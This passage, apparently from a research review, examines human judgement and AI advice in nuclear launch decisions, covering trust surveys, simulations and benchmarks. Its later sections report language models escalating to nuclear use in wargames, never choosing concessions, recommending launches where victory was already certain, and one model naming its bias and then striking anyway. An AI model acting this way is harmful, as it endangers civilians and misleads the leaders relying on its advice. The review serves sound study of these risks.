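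On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more under international rules than under no rules. Civilian deaths reduced trust the most, to 0.47 for the systems that caused the most deaths. Whether China or Russia also used the technology made no clear difference, which mildly eases the concern that rivalry alone would make officers trust AI.

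These preferences are sensible, but they do not show how the officers would behave, because the officers had no advice to accept or reject. Lushenko also notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Lushenko (2023) warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers can approve of technologies they do not trust. Officers who report low trust in a survey might therefore still allow an unreliable system into a command post.

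General standards of reliability may also be inadequate for nuclear warning. One officer wrote of strike systems that had no human to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy." Suppose warning software met that standard by catching 95% of attacks and giving false alarms in 5% of the periods without one. Under the illustrative priors used earlier, only about one alarm in 500 would be real in calm times, and about one in six in a crisis. Officers who have learned to ask for high accuracy would also have to learn to consider how rare attacks are.

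### Time pressure

The aircraft experiments imposed time limits on all participants, so they did not compare limited with unlimited time. Other researchers have varied the time available, mostly outside the military.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs stayed on the screen for 10, 5 or 2 seconds, and participants made a first decision before they saw the computer's. They relied on the computer more when they had less time.

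*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. For half of the images they had a 10-second countdown. The study measured how far each person moved from their original estimate towards the AI's, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning all the way. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

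A wrong AI estimate overturned a correct judgement in 38 of the 560 aided cases, or about 7%. Like the 3.9% for the cadets, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the AI was right. Half of the 38 came under time pressure, so the countdown did not make these reversals more common. It may have made them worse, because the average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, though each average covers only 19 cases. Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people's estimates of the same image can change over two weeks.

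The AI still reduced the pathologists' average error, from 15.3 to 12.2 points under time pressure and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a cut-off that matters for genetic testing. The AI's advice led the pathologists to correct 29 wrong judgements but to reverse 38 right ones. An AI can therefore improve estimates on average and still worsen decisions that depend on a threshold, as a president's choice between launching and waiting does.

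Experiments disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machine advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies with opposite results. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine providers, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to change their minds and accept an AI's recommendation when they had more time. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the correct advice. Participants chose their own pace, so those who took longer may have been more independent to begin with. Higher stakes seemed to make people defer more to wrong advice, though the trend was uncertain. If it is real, it counts against the hope that leaders will automatically become more careful in a nuclear crisis.

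These results probably conflict because extra time helps only if people have something useful to do with it. A pathologist can count more cells, and a warning officer can call the radar station. Someone with nothing more to check can only go over their first opinion again, which may make them more attached to it whether it is right or wrong.

When people see a machine's advice may matter as much as how long they have to decide. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, another experiment found that people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's advice before forming their own view. That order is attractive for routine work, but in nuclear warning it would remove an independent opinion, because the officer's judgement would start from the machine's. The aircraft experiments made participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which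 may be one reason so few followed wrong advice. An officer whose screen labels an object as a missile as soon as it appears has no chance to form a view first.

### Whether over-trust and under-trust need different remedies

Kahn and colleagues suggest that militaries may have to treat automation bias and algorithm aversion separately, because the cadets showed less of one and as much of the other. The cadets' results are weak evidence for this, given the doubts about how Kahn and colleagues counted rejections. Their best-known example of aversion is also doubtful. They write that the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected correct output from Aegis, but the crew seem to have believed that Aegis had identified the aircraft as hostile.

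Better evidence comes from attempts to change how much people trust a system. Seeing it fail lowers their trust, perhaps too far, while a persuasive explanation can raise their trust when it isn't deserved. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when explanations came with them, but much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Fluent explanations might win over an officer who distrusts a good system, but the officer would then be easier to mislead when the system failed.

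Changing how much officers trust an AI is different from improving their judgement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose officers accept 95% of the AI's correct alerts and 30% of its false ones. A frightening demonstration of the AI failing might reduce those figures to 60% and 10%, so they would catch more false alarms but also dismiss many more real attacks. Giving them a second sensor and practice in using it might instead produce 95% and 10%, which would avoid the trade-off that Schelling described in warning systems.

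Over-trust and under-trust need different remedies if those remedies only lower or raise trust. A trainer would first have to know which error a crew was making, and measuring only one could make the other worse. Training that helps people tell good advice from bad should reduce both errors. It would have to include correct alerts that look implausible and false ones that look convincing, and trainers would have to score the two separately. None of these experiments tested such a programme, although trials with pilots and plant operators have come closer. The experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas a nuclear warning passes through a group.

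The acceptable level of under-trust also depends on a person's job. A president with survivable submarines loses fairly little by disregarding an AI's advice to launch at once. A warning officer who dismisses a correct alert may deprive the president of several of the few minutes available. It would be reasonable to train the president to be very hard to persuade, and the officer to pass on an uncertain alert quickly, with the reasons for doubting it.

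## Simulated nuclear crises with people in the leader's seat

A simulated crisis can reproduce parts of a president's situation that a picture of an aircraft cannot, such as a warning that may be false, a countdown, officers on the phone and a short list of strike plans. Researchers can record what people choose, ask them why, and put several people in the room together. But participants know that nobody will die because of their choices.

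### The Nuclear Biscuit

The best-known example is the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the president's code card. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, designed it with Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a summary of an interview with Weiner, Riles describes participants taking office as president and then learning of an incoming nuclear strike. An alarm sounds, and an officer leads them to a secure room where a clock counts down from 15 minutes (D'Agostino, 2022, *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*). Strategic Command then calls and presses for a decision before the time runs out. In QR Code Press' *New virtual reality simulation takes you into the US nuclear bunker*, the attack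 consists of 299 missiles from Russia.

The clock shows how long the president has before the attack destroys the American silo missiles. Riles's outline of the interview mentions seven minutes to decide, about the same as in Blair's timeline, so the briefing probably takes up much of the remaining time. Participants receive three options, all nuclear strikes. According to ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reprint of a newspaper account, the simulation ends when a military aide displays the codes for ordering the launch, so participants don't see what happens next.

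Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. One published account reports that 90% of 79 participants launched, while Riles reports two-thirds. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference if both figures describe the same kind of participant in the same conditions, because 90% among 79 people is compatible with a true rate of roughly 81% to 95%.

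The 90% and two-thirds figures more likely count different groups. CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), an announcement of a talk by Weiner, describes one experiment and two "controlled observations". The 90% figure fits what Kütt told reporters around the time of the study, that "only very few decided not to respond". The two-thirds figure may include people who saw a different version, but this is a guess. In *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited their data with a research archive. The data include transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, so they should settle the question. For now, the safest conclusion is that a clear majority launched, though perhaps not nine in ten.

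In those interviews, participants said they had wanted more information but felt pressure to decide anyway. Weiner told reporters that some had picked an option just to get it over with, according to Futurism's *Princeton Researchers Create Terrifying VR Simulation of Nuke Attack*. She also told Riles that people fell back on learned language and habits, and tried to protect military assets more than human lives. Under Schelling's rule, protecting silo missiles justifies a launch only if the leader is almost certain that the attack is real, and participants had heard that it might not be.

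The campaign group Global Zero co-sponsored the project. In its *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, the group's director calls for an end to launch on warning, and Weiner lists raising awareness as an aim alongside research. These aims don't make the results wrong, but a designer's choices about the time limit and the options can have a large effect on how many people launch.

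### An option not to launch

None of the three options on the list was to hold fire, so participants who didn't want to launch had to think of refusing themselves. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a later survey experiment in which Weiner tested how much this matters. More people chose not to launch when the list included "don't launch". Many of the extra refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

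This makes the simulation's launch rate harder to interpret, because some of those who launched may have wanted to hold back and settled for the smallest strike on the list. Weiner concludes that a real briefing must present not launching as prominently as any strike. The change is easy to make, and a president who wants to launch still could. But the published descriptions don't give the size of the effect, and *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, still listed Weiner's paper on the subject as a manuscript.

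### Choosing a "better" bomb

A much larger study examined how the list of options affects a decision to use nuclear weapons first. Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults online in autumn 2024 for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (*Texas National Security Review*, June 2026). Each respondent read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win, then chose between continuing the war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner.

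The researchers varied how many American troops would die if the war went on, from 100 to 40,000, and left the number out of one version. The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians in half of the surveys and 2 million in the other half.

The number of troops at risk had a large effect on support for a nuclear strike. Support for the 100,000-death strike rose from 14% when the article gave no number to 50% when 40,000 troops were at risk. For the 2-million-death strike, it rose from 15% to 36%. More than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers. A strike that would save 8,000 of 20,000 troops also won less support than one that would save all 8,000 troops at risk.

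Civilian deaths mattered much less. On average, 31.6% supported the smaller strike and 27.6% the larger one, which would kill 20 times as many people. The researchers attribute this to psychic numbing, the tendency of feelings not to grow in proportion to the number of victims. The averages understate respondents' sensitivity to civilian deaths, though, because the gap was 14 points when 40,000 troops were at risk. Numbing is also only one explanation for a small gap. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons are always wrong will reject both strikes, and someone who wants to punish Iran may accept both.

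Later in the survey, everyone chose again, this time with both strikes and the ground war on the list.

| | First saw the 100,000-death strike | First saw the 2-million-death strike |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the one strike on offer | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Supported either strike when both were on offer | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| Chose the 2-million-death strike when both were on offer | 4.0% | 5.1% |

Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose by about 12 points. Roughly one in five of those who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller bomb, including one who called it "kind of like a bargain".

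Not all of this rise is an error of judgement. Someone who would accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million could not express that view the first time. In the other group, 31.6% backed the smaller strike when it was the only one on offer, which suggests that such people account for about 4 of the 12 points. The other 8 points probably come from having considered the larger strike first, because by then both groups were choosing from the same list. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

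Some accounts of the study misreport this result. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, by Post, Slovic and McDermott, attributes it to the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes an existing one more attractive. But the study tested for that by offering the 2-million-death strike alongside the smaller one, and total support for the strikes rose by less than a percentage point. NTI's *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions* says the 100,000-death strike was the most common choice, but about 70% of all preferences were for the ground war.

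A planner may add a limited strike to a list of massive ones to give the president a more restrained choice. In this study, adding one moved people away from the worst option, but it also led people who would otherwise have used no nuclear weapon to use one.

Support for a strike was also linked to personality. The researchers counted how many of eight punitive attitudes each person held, such as support for the death penalty or a belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those with five or more were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those with none or one. Overall, Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (44% against 21%), but among highly punitive people, support was 47% in both parties. The strongest predictor was saying that 100,000 deaths felt "somehow better" than 2 million. Support for the smaller strike was on average 46 points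 higher among people who said this, but the figure deserves less weight because respondents rated the feeling after they had chosen and may have been justifying their choice.

### From survey respondents to presidents

The respondents had to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon first in a war they expected to win. They faced no incoming missiles and no countdown. Their answers therefore apply to a president considering a limited strike over days, and only indirectly to one with seven minutes to respond to a warning.

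Post, Slovic and McDermott argue that leaders have the same kind of brain as everyone else and that expertise doesn't make them immune to its basic tendencies. That may be true, but it doesn't mean those tendencies are equally strong in every group. West Point cadets followed wrong machine advice less often than other young people, and British MPs judged automated threats differently from the public. The closest evidence on the armed forces comes from a question Post, Slovic and McDermott asked about a hypothetical attack on the United States. In a military sample, 89% expected to feel high levels of anger and 29% high levels of fear. This is worrying because anger tends to make people accept more risk, though people are often poor at predicting their own emotions.

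The study is also weak evidence for the suggestion in NTI's summary that the norm against nuclear use is fading. According to Scientific American, about 56% of respondents in a 2017 study approved a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 troops. In the 2024 surveys, support for that strike was 50%, even with 40,000 troops at risk. The samples and wording differ, so this doesn't prove that the norm has strengthened either.

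*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* ends by proposing that every list of nuclear options include real non-nuclear ones, and that procedures require structured dissent and time to deliberate. It also recommends that leaders and their staff learn about the long-term effects of nuclear war beforehand, through simulations and stories that make the harm vivid. The paper also calls for an end to the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Post told NTI that, at a minimum, the president could be required to consult widely when a decision is not urgent.

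Only the proposal about the list has experimental support. Requiring deliberation is easy for a decision about Iran but very hard during a missile attack. Making harm vivid could backfire if the briefing dwells on American victims, since the prospect of American deaths raised support for a strike.

Respondents had accurate casualty figures but still gave them little weight. Slovic and Lin (2026) therefore argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that more accurate AI would not be enough to protect a leader from bad judgement. They also expect AI to deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In their example, the danger comes from a worried official's interpretation. An AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and the official reads the movement as possible preparation.

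The overload argument is plausible, but no test of it appears in the survey or the published accounts of the Nuclear Biscuit. Researchers could test it by giving some participants three messages during the countdown and others the same content split across thirty.

### One crisis played three times

In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) report on a workshop that added AI to a group's deliberations. The European Leadership Network, a security policy organisation, recruited participants from its network for younger specialists. The participants included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers from Europe, North America and Australia. In groups, they played the same nuclear crisis three times on a prototype computer simulation.

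In the first round, groups had diplomatic options, received intelligence updates and discussed their choices among themselves. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept all of this and added automated warnings about bias, which appeared before groups discussed each choice. The warnings marked points where bias might enter but did not recommend an action.

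Participants said they treated the AI's output as confirmation when it matched what their group expected. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. When it contradicted the group, they tended to set it aside without exploring why they disagreed. Few groups could identify moments when users would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they would detect an error in it. Some participants thought that leaders who were unsure of themselves might rely on the AI too much.

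Selective trust in an AI can be reasonable, because a surprising claim should need more evidence than an expected one. It becomes a mistake when a group treats the AI's agreement as confirmation even though both used the same data.

The workshop's impressions seem to conflict with Tao's experiment, in which many people followed a previously reliable AI and launched. This may be because Tao's participants had seen the AI succeed and didn't have to defend a view in front of colleagues. If so, the same officer might defer to software when alone on a night shift but dismiss it once a conference had formed an opinion. Nobody has tested this directly. An experiment could record each person's estimate before the AI reports, randomly decide whether the AI agrees with them, and compare how much people revise their estimates.

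Participants noticed that groups also deferred to people who spoke with confidence or seemed to have technical expertise, even though the exercise was informal and had no ranks. Once a group had a provisional view, reopening it felt socially difficult. Not every group behaved like this, and many had active disagreements. Deference would probably be greater in a real nuclear conference, where participants have ranks and less time.

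Before the simulation began, many participants assumed that a conciliatory signal from an adversary would be a trick, which would make it hard for later evidence to reassure them. They also thought leaders might fear looking hesitant more than they fear overreacting. A leader with this fear counts damage to their own reputation as part of the loss from waiting, and so will launch on weaker evidence than the country's interests justify.

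These findings are all impressions. Pogrebna and Paul don't report the number of participants or the results by round, and much of the discussion was about how real leaders might behave. Even with measurements, the results would have been hard to interpret because every group received the bias warnings last, after playing the same crisis twice. Any improvement could have come from the warnings or from practice. Giving half of the groups the warnings from the beginning would have separated the two effects.

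The report's main design principle is that a decision process should expose bias and build doubt into its structure. Software should make people state their assumptions, show them alternative explanations and simulate different courses of events. For this to work, users must be able to inspect the software's reasoning, and they must care about how they reach a decision as well as about the forecast.

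These principles are sensible but general. In a warning conference, for example, the most junior specialist could speak first, and one officer could have the standing job of arguing that the alarm is false. Both might take less than a minute, and the officer could object without seeming disloyal. But the others might come to treat the objection as a ritual and stop listening.

### What imaginary stakes can reveal

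A simulation can't reproduce the fear of a real attack, but this doesn't show which way the results are wrong. Real fear might make a president more cautious than a student in a headset, or less able to think of options that aren't on the list.

A more specific problem is that participants who put on a headset to experience a nuclear crisis have good reason to expect an attack, whereas a real president would know that every previous warning had been false. In the terms of the earlier example, the simulation gives participants a very high prior. They may also feel that launching is part of the role, or be curious to see what happens. These influences all raise the launch rate, so the figures of two-thirds and 90% probably overstate how many of the same people would launch in reality.

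Comparisons between two versions of a simulation are more trustworthy than the launch rate in either, because both groups have the same expectations and neither faces real danger. If adding "don't launch" to the list of options reduces launches among people who all know the crisis is invented, the list is affecting their choices. The effect might be larger or smaller for a president, but its direction seems likely to be the same. Simulations are therefore better for choosing between procedures than for predicting a leader's decision.

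Even this needs many participants. If researchers divided 79 people between two lists of options, they would have about a four in five chance of detecting a fall in launches from 90% to 65%. They would probably miss a fall to 80%, although a procedure that prevented one mistaken launch in ten would be well worth having. Researchers can recruit thousands of people for surveys, but surveys don't recreate the countdown or the room. They could reasonably compare many procedures by survey, then test the most promising in a full simulation, with officials where possible.

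### Whether a simulation can also train people

Weiner and Kütt showed the Nuclear Biscuit at the Munich Security Conference in 2020, and more than 30 senior congressional staff tried it in January 2022, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. Richard Burt, a former American arms negotiator, said that people "come out a changed person". This is good evidence that the experience is memorable, but it doesn't show that anyone would decide better afterwards. Testing that would require putting participants through a second simulated crisis some weeks later and comparing them with a group that had only read about the first.

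As it stands, the simulation is better suited to raising awareness than to training. It ends before participants learn whether the attack was real, so they get no feedback on their judgement. Repeated use could also do harm. Weiner found that people under pressure fall back on what they have learned, and practising with three strike options would teach a leader that the task is to choose between strikes.

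A training version would need several crises, some with real attacks and some with false alarms. Trainers should score how participants used the evidence, since a careful decision can still turn out badly. They could record whether participants asked which sensors had reported, whether those sensors were independent, what would be lost by waiting for the radars, and whether not launching was an option. These questions are short enough to ask in seven minutes. If the scenario includes an AI adviser, trainers could also record whether participants questioned its output as closely when they agreed with it as when they didn't.

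The same session can't easily serve as both training and research, because people who have practised asking the right questions no longer show how an unprepared leader would behave. Researchers could avoid this by recording each participant's first simulated crisis as data and using the later ones for teaching. National leaders would be the most valuable participants, but governments keep their exercises mostly secret, so outside researchers will probably have to rely on former officials and senior staff.

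## How AI models behave as players and advisers in simulated crises

The people in these simulated crises got their advice from officers, colleagues or scripted software. A real leader short of time might get it from a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that learns from huge amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. Most researchers who have tested such models in simulated crises had them play a state and choose its moves. Fewer have asked a model to advise a person, although that is much closer to how governments might use one. The difference matters because a player usually tries to win, and a game's rules may reward moves that no sensible adviser would recommend.

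### Three models playing nuclear leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Every turn, each side chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. Before acting, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced its intention, which could be a bluff. The side with the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made the action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

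In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening the other's cities. The counts below follow from Payne's percentages. Each model has 14 appearances because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Threat to cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
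|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through accidents |

The 95% figure may overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon. Payne's scale ranks a threat against cities above a battlefield strike, so a model that only made the threat would count as having passed the level of tactical use. Payne mentions three such threats made before any model had used a weapon.

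The lack of concessions is harder to explain away. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions to the opponent, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of moves. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several battlefield strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, points out that both games then ended immediately. GPT-5.2 therefore had no chance to tell its opponent about the accident, which a leader with a hotline would probably try to do.

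### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a distant limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use far more often when games had a deadline. Without a deadline, it did so in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it did so in all eight games and won six. Claude typically peaked at a threat against cities in both kinds of game. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it very restrained.

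The experiment doesn't show that time pressure makes models dangerous, because the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. One story included a warning that a massive enemy strike was coming and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, a government facing annihilation had to consider every option. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running each story both with and without a deadline would do so.

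The deadline changed what the models stood to lose by waiting, but they still had as much opportunity to reason on the last turn as on the first. A president with seven minutes to decide also has less time to think.

The rules gave the models other reasons to escalate. More violent moves gained territory, civilian deaths did not affect who won, and a threat against cities had its full effect only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. A model that played to win would therefore find nuclear weapons useful. The results are better evidence of how these models behave when given a badly chosen goal than of the advice they would produce for a president.

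In the scenario where defeat meant the end of the regime, GPT-5.2 wrote that its "existential framing and time pressure" might bias it towards worst-case interpretations. Six turns later, it chose multiple nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled". A leader taking advice from a model shouldn't assume that it has corrected for its biases just because it has acknowledged them.

### Models asked for a recommendation

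*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what eight models recommended in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Of these, 76 were about escalation in a crisis, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

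They didn't mark any answer as correct. Their main score is the share of answers that recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons, which ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation at all more often than any other model (58%).

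The models were much less consistent than this restraint might suggest.

| Model | Prompts with the same answer all five times | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

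On about a quarter of escalation prompts, then, chance might determine whether an official who asked only once received a nuclear or a non-nuclear recommendation. Staff could easily ask the same question several times and show the leader how much the answers varied. Wide variation would be a good reason to distrust the advice, but consistency would be a weaker reason to trust it, because repeated answers from one model are not independent. The most consistent model also recommended nuclear use most often.

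The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since states have different forces and doctrines. It may also reflect what people have written about those states. The benchmark can't separate these explanations and has no answers from human experts for comparison.

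Its fixed options also exclude the advice a president might need most during a missile warning, which is to get more information first. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

### How the wording changes the advice

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got far more launch recommendations from models acting as advisers. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a game against a rival without nuclear weapons. A launch would win the game immediately, with no risk of retaliation. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the task as a game partly because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear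 strike.

In one version, Alpha was already certain to win without launching. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still recommended a launch in all 30 of their English runs. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 79%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

When Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40% to zero and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 53% to 13%. Telling Sonnet to write out all of its analysis in English had an even larger effect, raising its launch rate from 40% to 93%. When the prompt stayed in English but Sonnet was told to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. An official might ask for fuller reasoning in the hope of getting more careful advice, but in this test that instruction more than doubled the launch rate.

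All three studies included GPT-5.2. It recommended a launch in all of Touchent's English runs but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. In Payne's games, its behaviour depended on the type of scenario. The choice of models therefore can't fully explain the differences between the studies. GPT-5.2 has no single rate of choosing or recommending nuclear use, so a government would have to test the exact system it planned to use, with the same instructions, documents and language.

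It would also have to test how the system responds to a person who already has a plan. None of these three studies did this, but *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) did, with a model advising an imaginary vice-president on business investments. The model supported putting more money into an earlier choice in about 3% of cases when the vice-president proposed doing so, and in about 49% when the vice-president proposed the alternative. Nobody knows whether models would contradict a president in the same way, but the result shows that a model's advice can depend heavily on what the person proposes.

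### Comparisons with experts and attempts to reduce escalation

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared models with people in the same scenarios. The best comparison is an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams to advise the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams in the same wargame. Players could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

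GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while the more advanced GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only 10 and 9. After a first move aimed at calming the crisis, 65% of human teams acted aggressively in the second move, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

The simulated discussions were also too polite. The advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them they had to discuss the issue. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. A leader who used such a model to rehearse a cabinet meeting, or to guess how a particular rival would react, might have seen much less variety than there is among real people.

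In an earlier wargame, summarised in a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted that game in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* to see whether ordinary users could reduce such escalation. A small open model, Mistral-7B, played eight nations for 14 simulated days.

Reducing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Asking the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times across ten baseline simulations. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

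The improvement is real, but a lower score doesn't mean better advice. The study didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Lowering the temperature mainly makes a model give its most likely answer more often, and that answer may be wrong. Short instructions can make a model more aggressive as well as calmer, as the change in Sonnet's launch rate suggests. These methods are worth using, but the adviser's behaviour still depends on whoever writes the prompt.

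All of this evidence comes from models whose makers have since released newer ones. Payne expected newer versions to replace the tested models soon, and by August Touchent was testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 where Payne had used Sonnet 4. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites work from 2025 by Xu and colleagues that found similar escalation in 12 models newer than those in the earlier wargame, so the problem persisted in the next generation. It is unclear whether it has become better or worse since then, because the 2026 studies all used different games.

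### Whether a machine might choose better than a leader

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, make an unusual case for giving machines more authority. They suggest that an AI designed to consider risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI designed only for support. They expect officers in fast wars to fall behind the machines and cope by approving recommendations in batches, accepting them without scrutiny, or changing the system's settings. The officers would then seem to be in control without really deciding anything. They also cite an experiment in which people judged job applicants as less human when an algorithm had selected them.

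Most of this argument doesn't apply to a president, who would face one enormous decision rather than thousands of targets. The point about compassion is more serious. Surveys by Slovic and colleagues showed how little weight people may give to the number of deaths. A machine could be built to count every death equally, so human judgement isn't a very high standard.

But the models tested so far do not reliably take victims into account. In Touchent's English runs with Sonnet, in the version where Alpha was already winning, the model's reasoning included moral language in only 13 of 30 runs, although the requests were identical. The model launched in 1 of those 13 runs and in 11 of the other 17. This difference doesn't prove that the moral language caused the restraint.

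In a later article, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that militaries should settle the question by testing AI against the best human experts. Such a test is fair for parts of the nuclear problem, such as telling a false alarm from a real launch in simulated sensor data, but there is no agreed way to judge whether the AI or the expert made the better launch decision.

Forecasting has such a score, because later events show who was right. AI has come close to the best human forecasters, and Lamparth and colleagues suggest that language models could improve people's own forecasts. AI is therefore worth consulting on questions with observable answers, such as whether a rival will recall its diplomats or disperse its missile launchers this week. AI could also help estimate the prior probability of an attack, although those estimates can't be tested against past cases because there has never been a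 nuclear missile attack.

### Too little data and too little time

Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports a debate from January 2025 on whether AI should help at all in nuclear command. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, made the usual argument that faster processing would leave the leader more time. Paul Scharre replied that there is no data from nuclear wars to train such a system on. He also said that AI can't adapt to new situations, so it should be expected to fail in a nuclear crisis.

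Scharre's claim about novelty now looks too strong, because models have become much better at unfamiliar problems, including forecasting events that happened after their training. The lack of data is still a serious objection. Software can learn to recognise a rocket plume from test launches, but nobody can check its judgement of a frightened government's intentions against past nuclear wars. Scharre's warning about a long peacetime record also still holds, because years of good performance in calm conditions would give officers no evidence from a real crisis.

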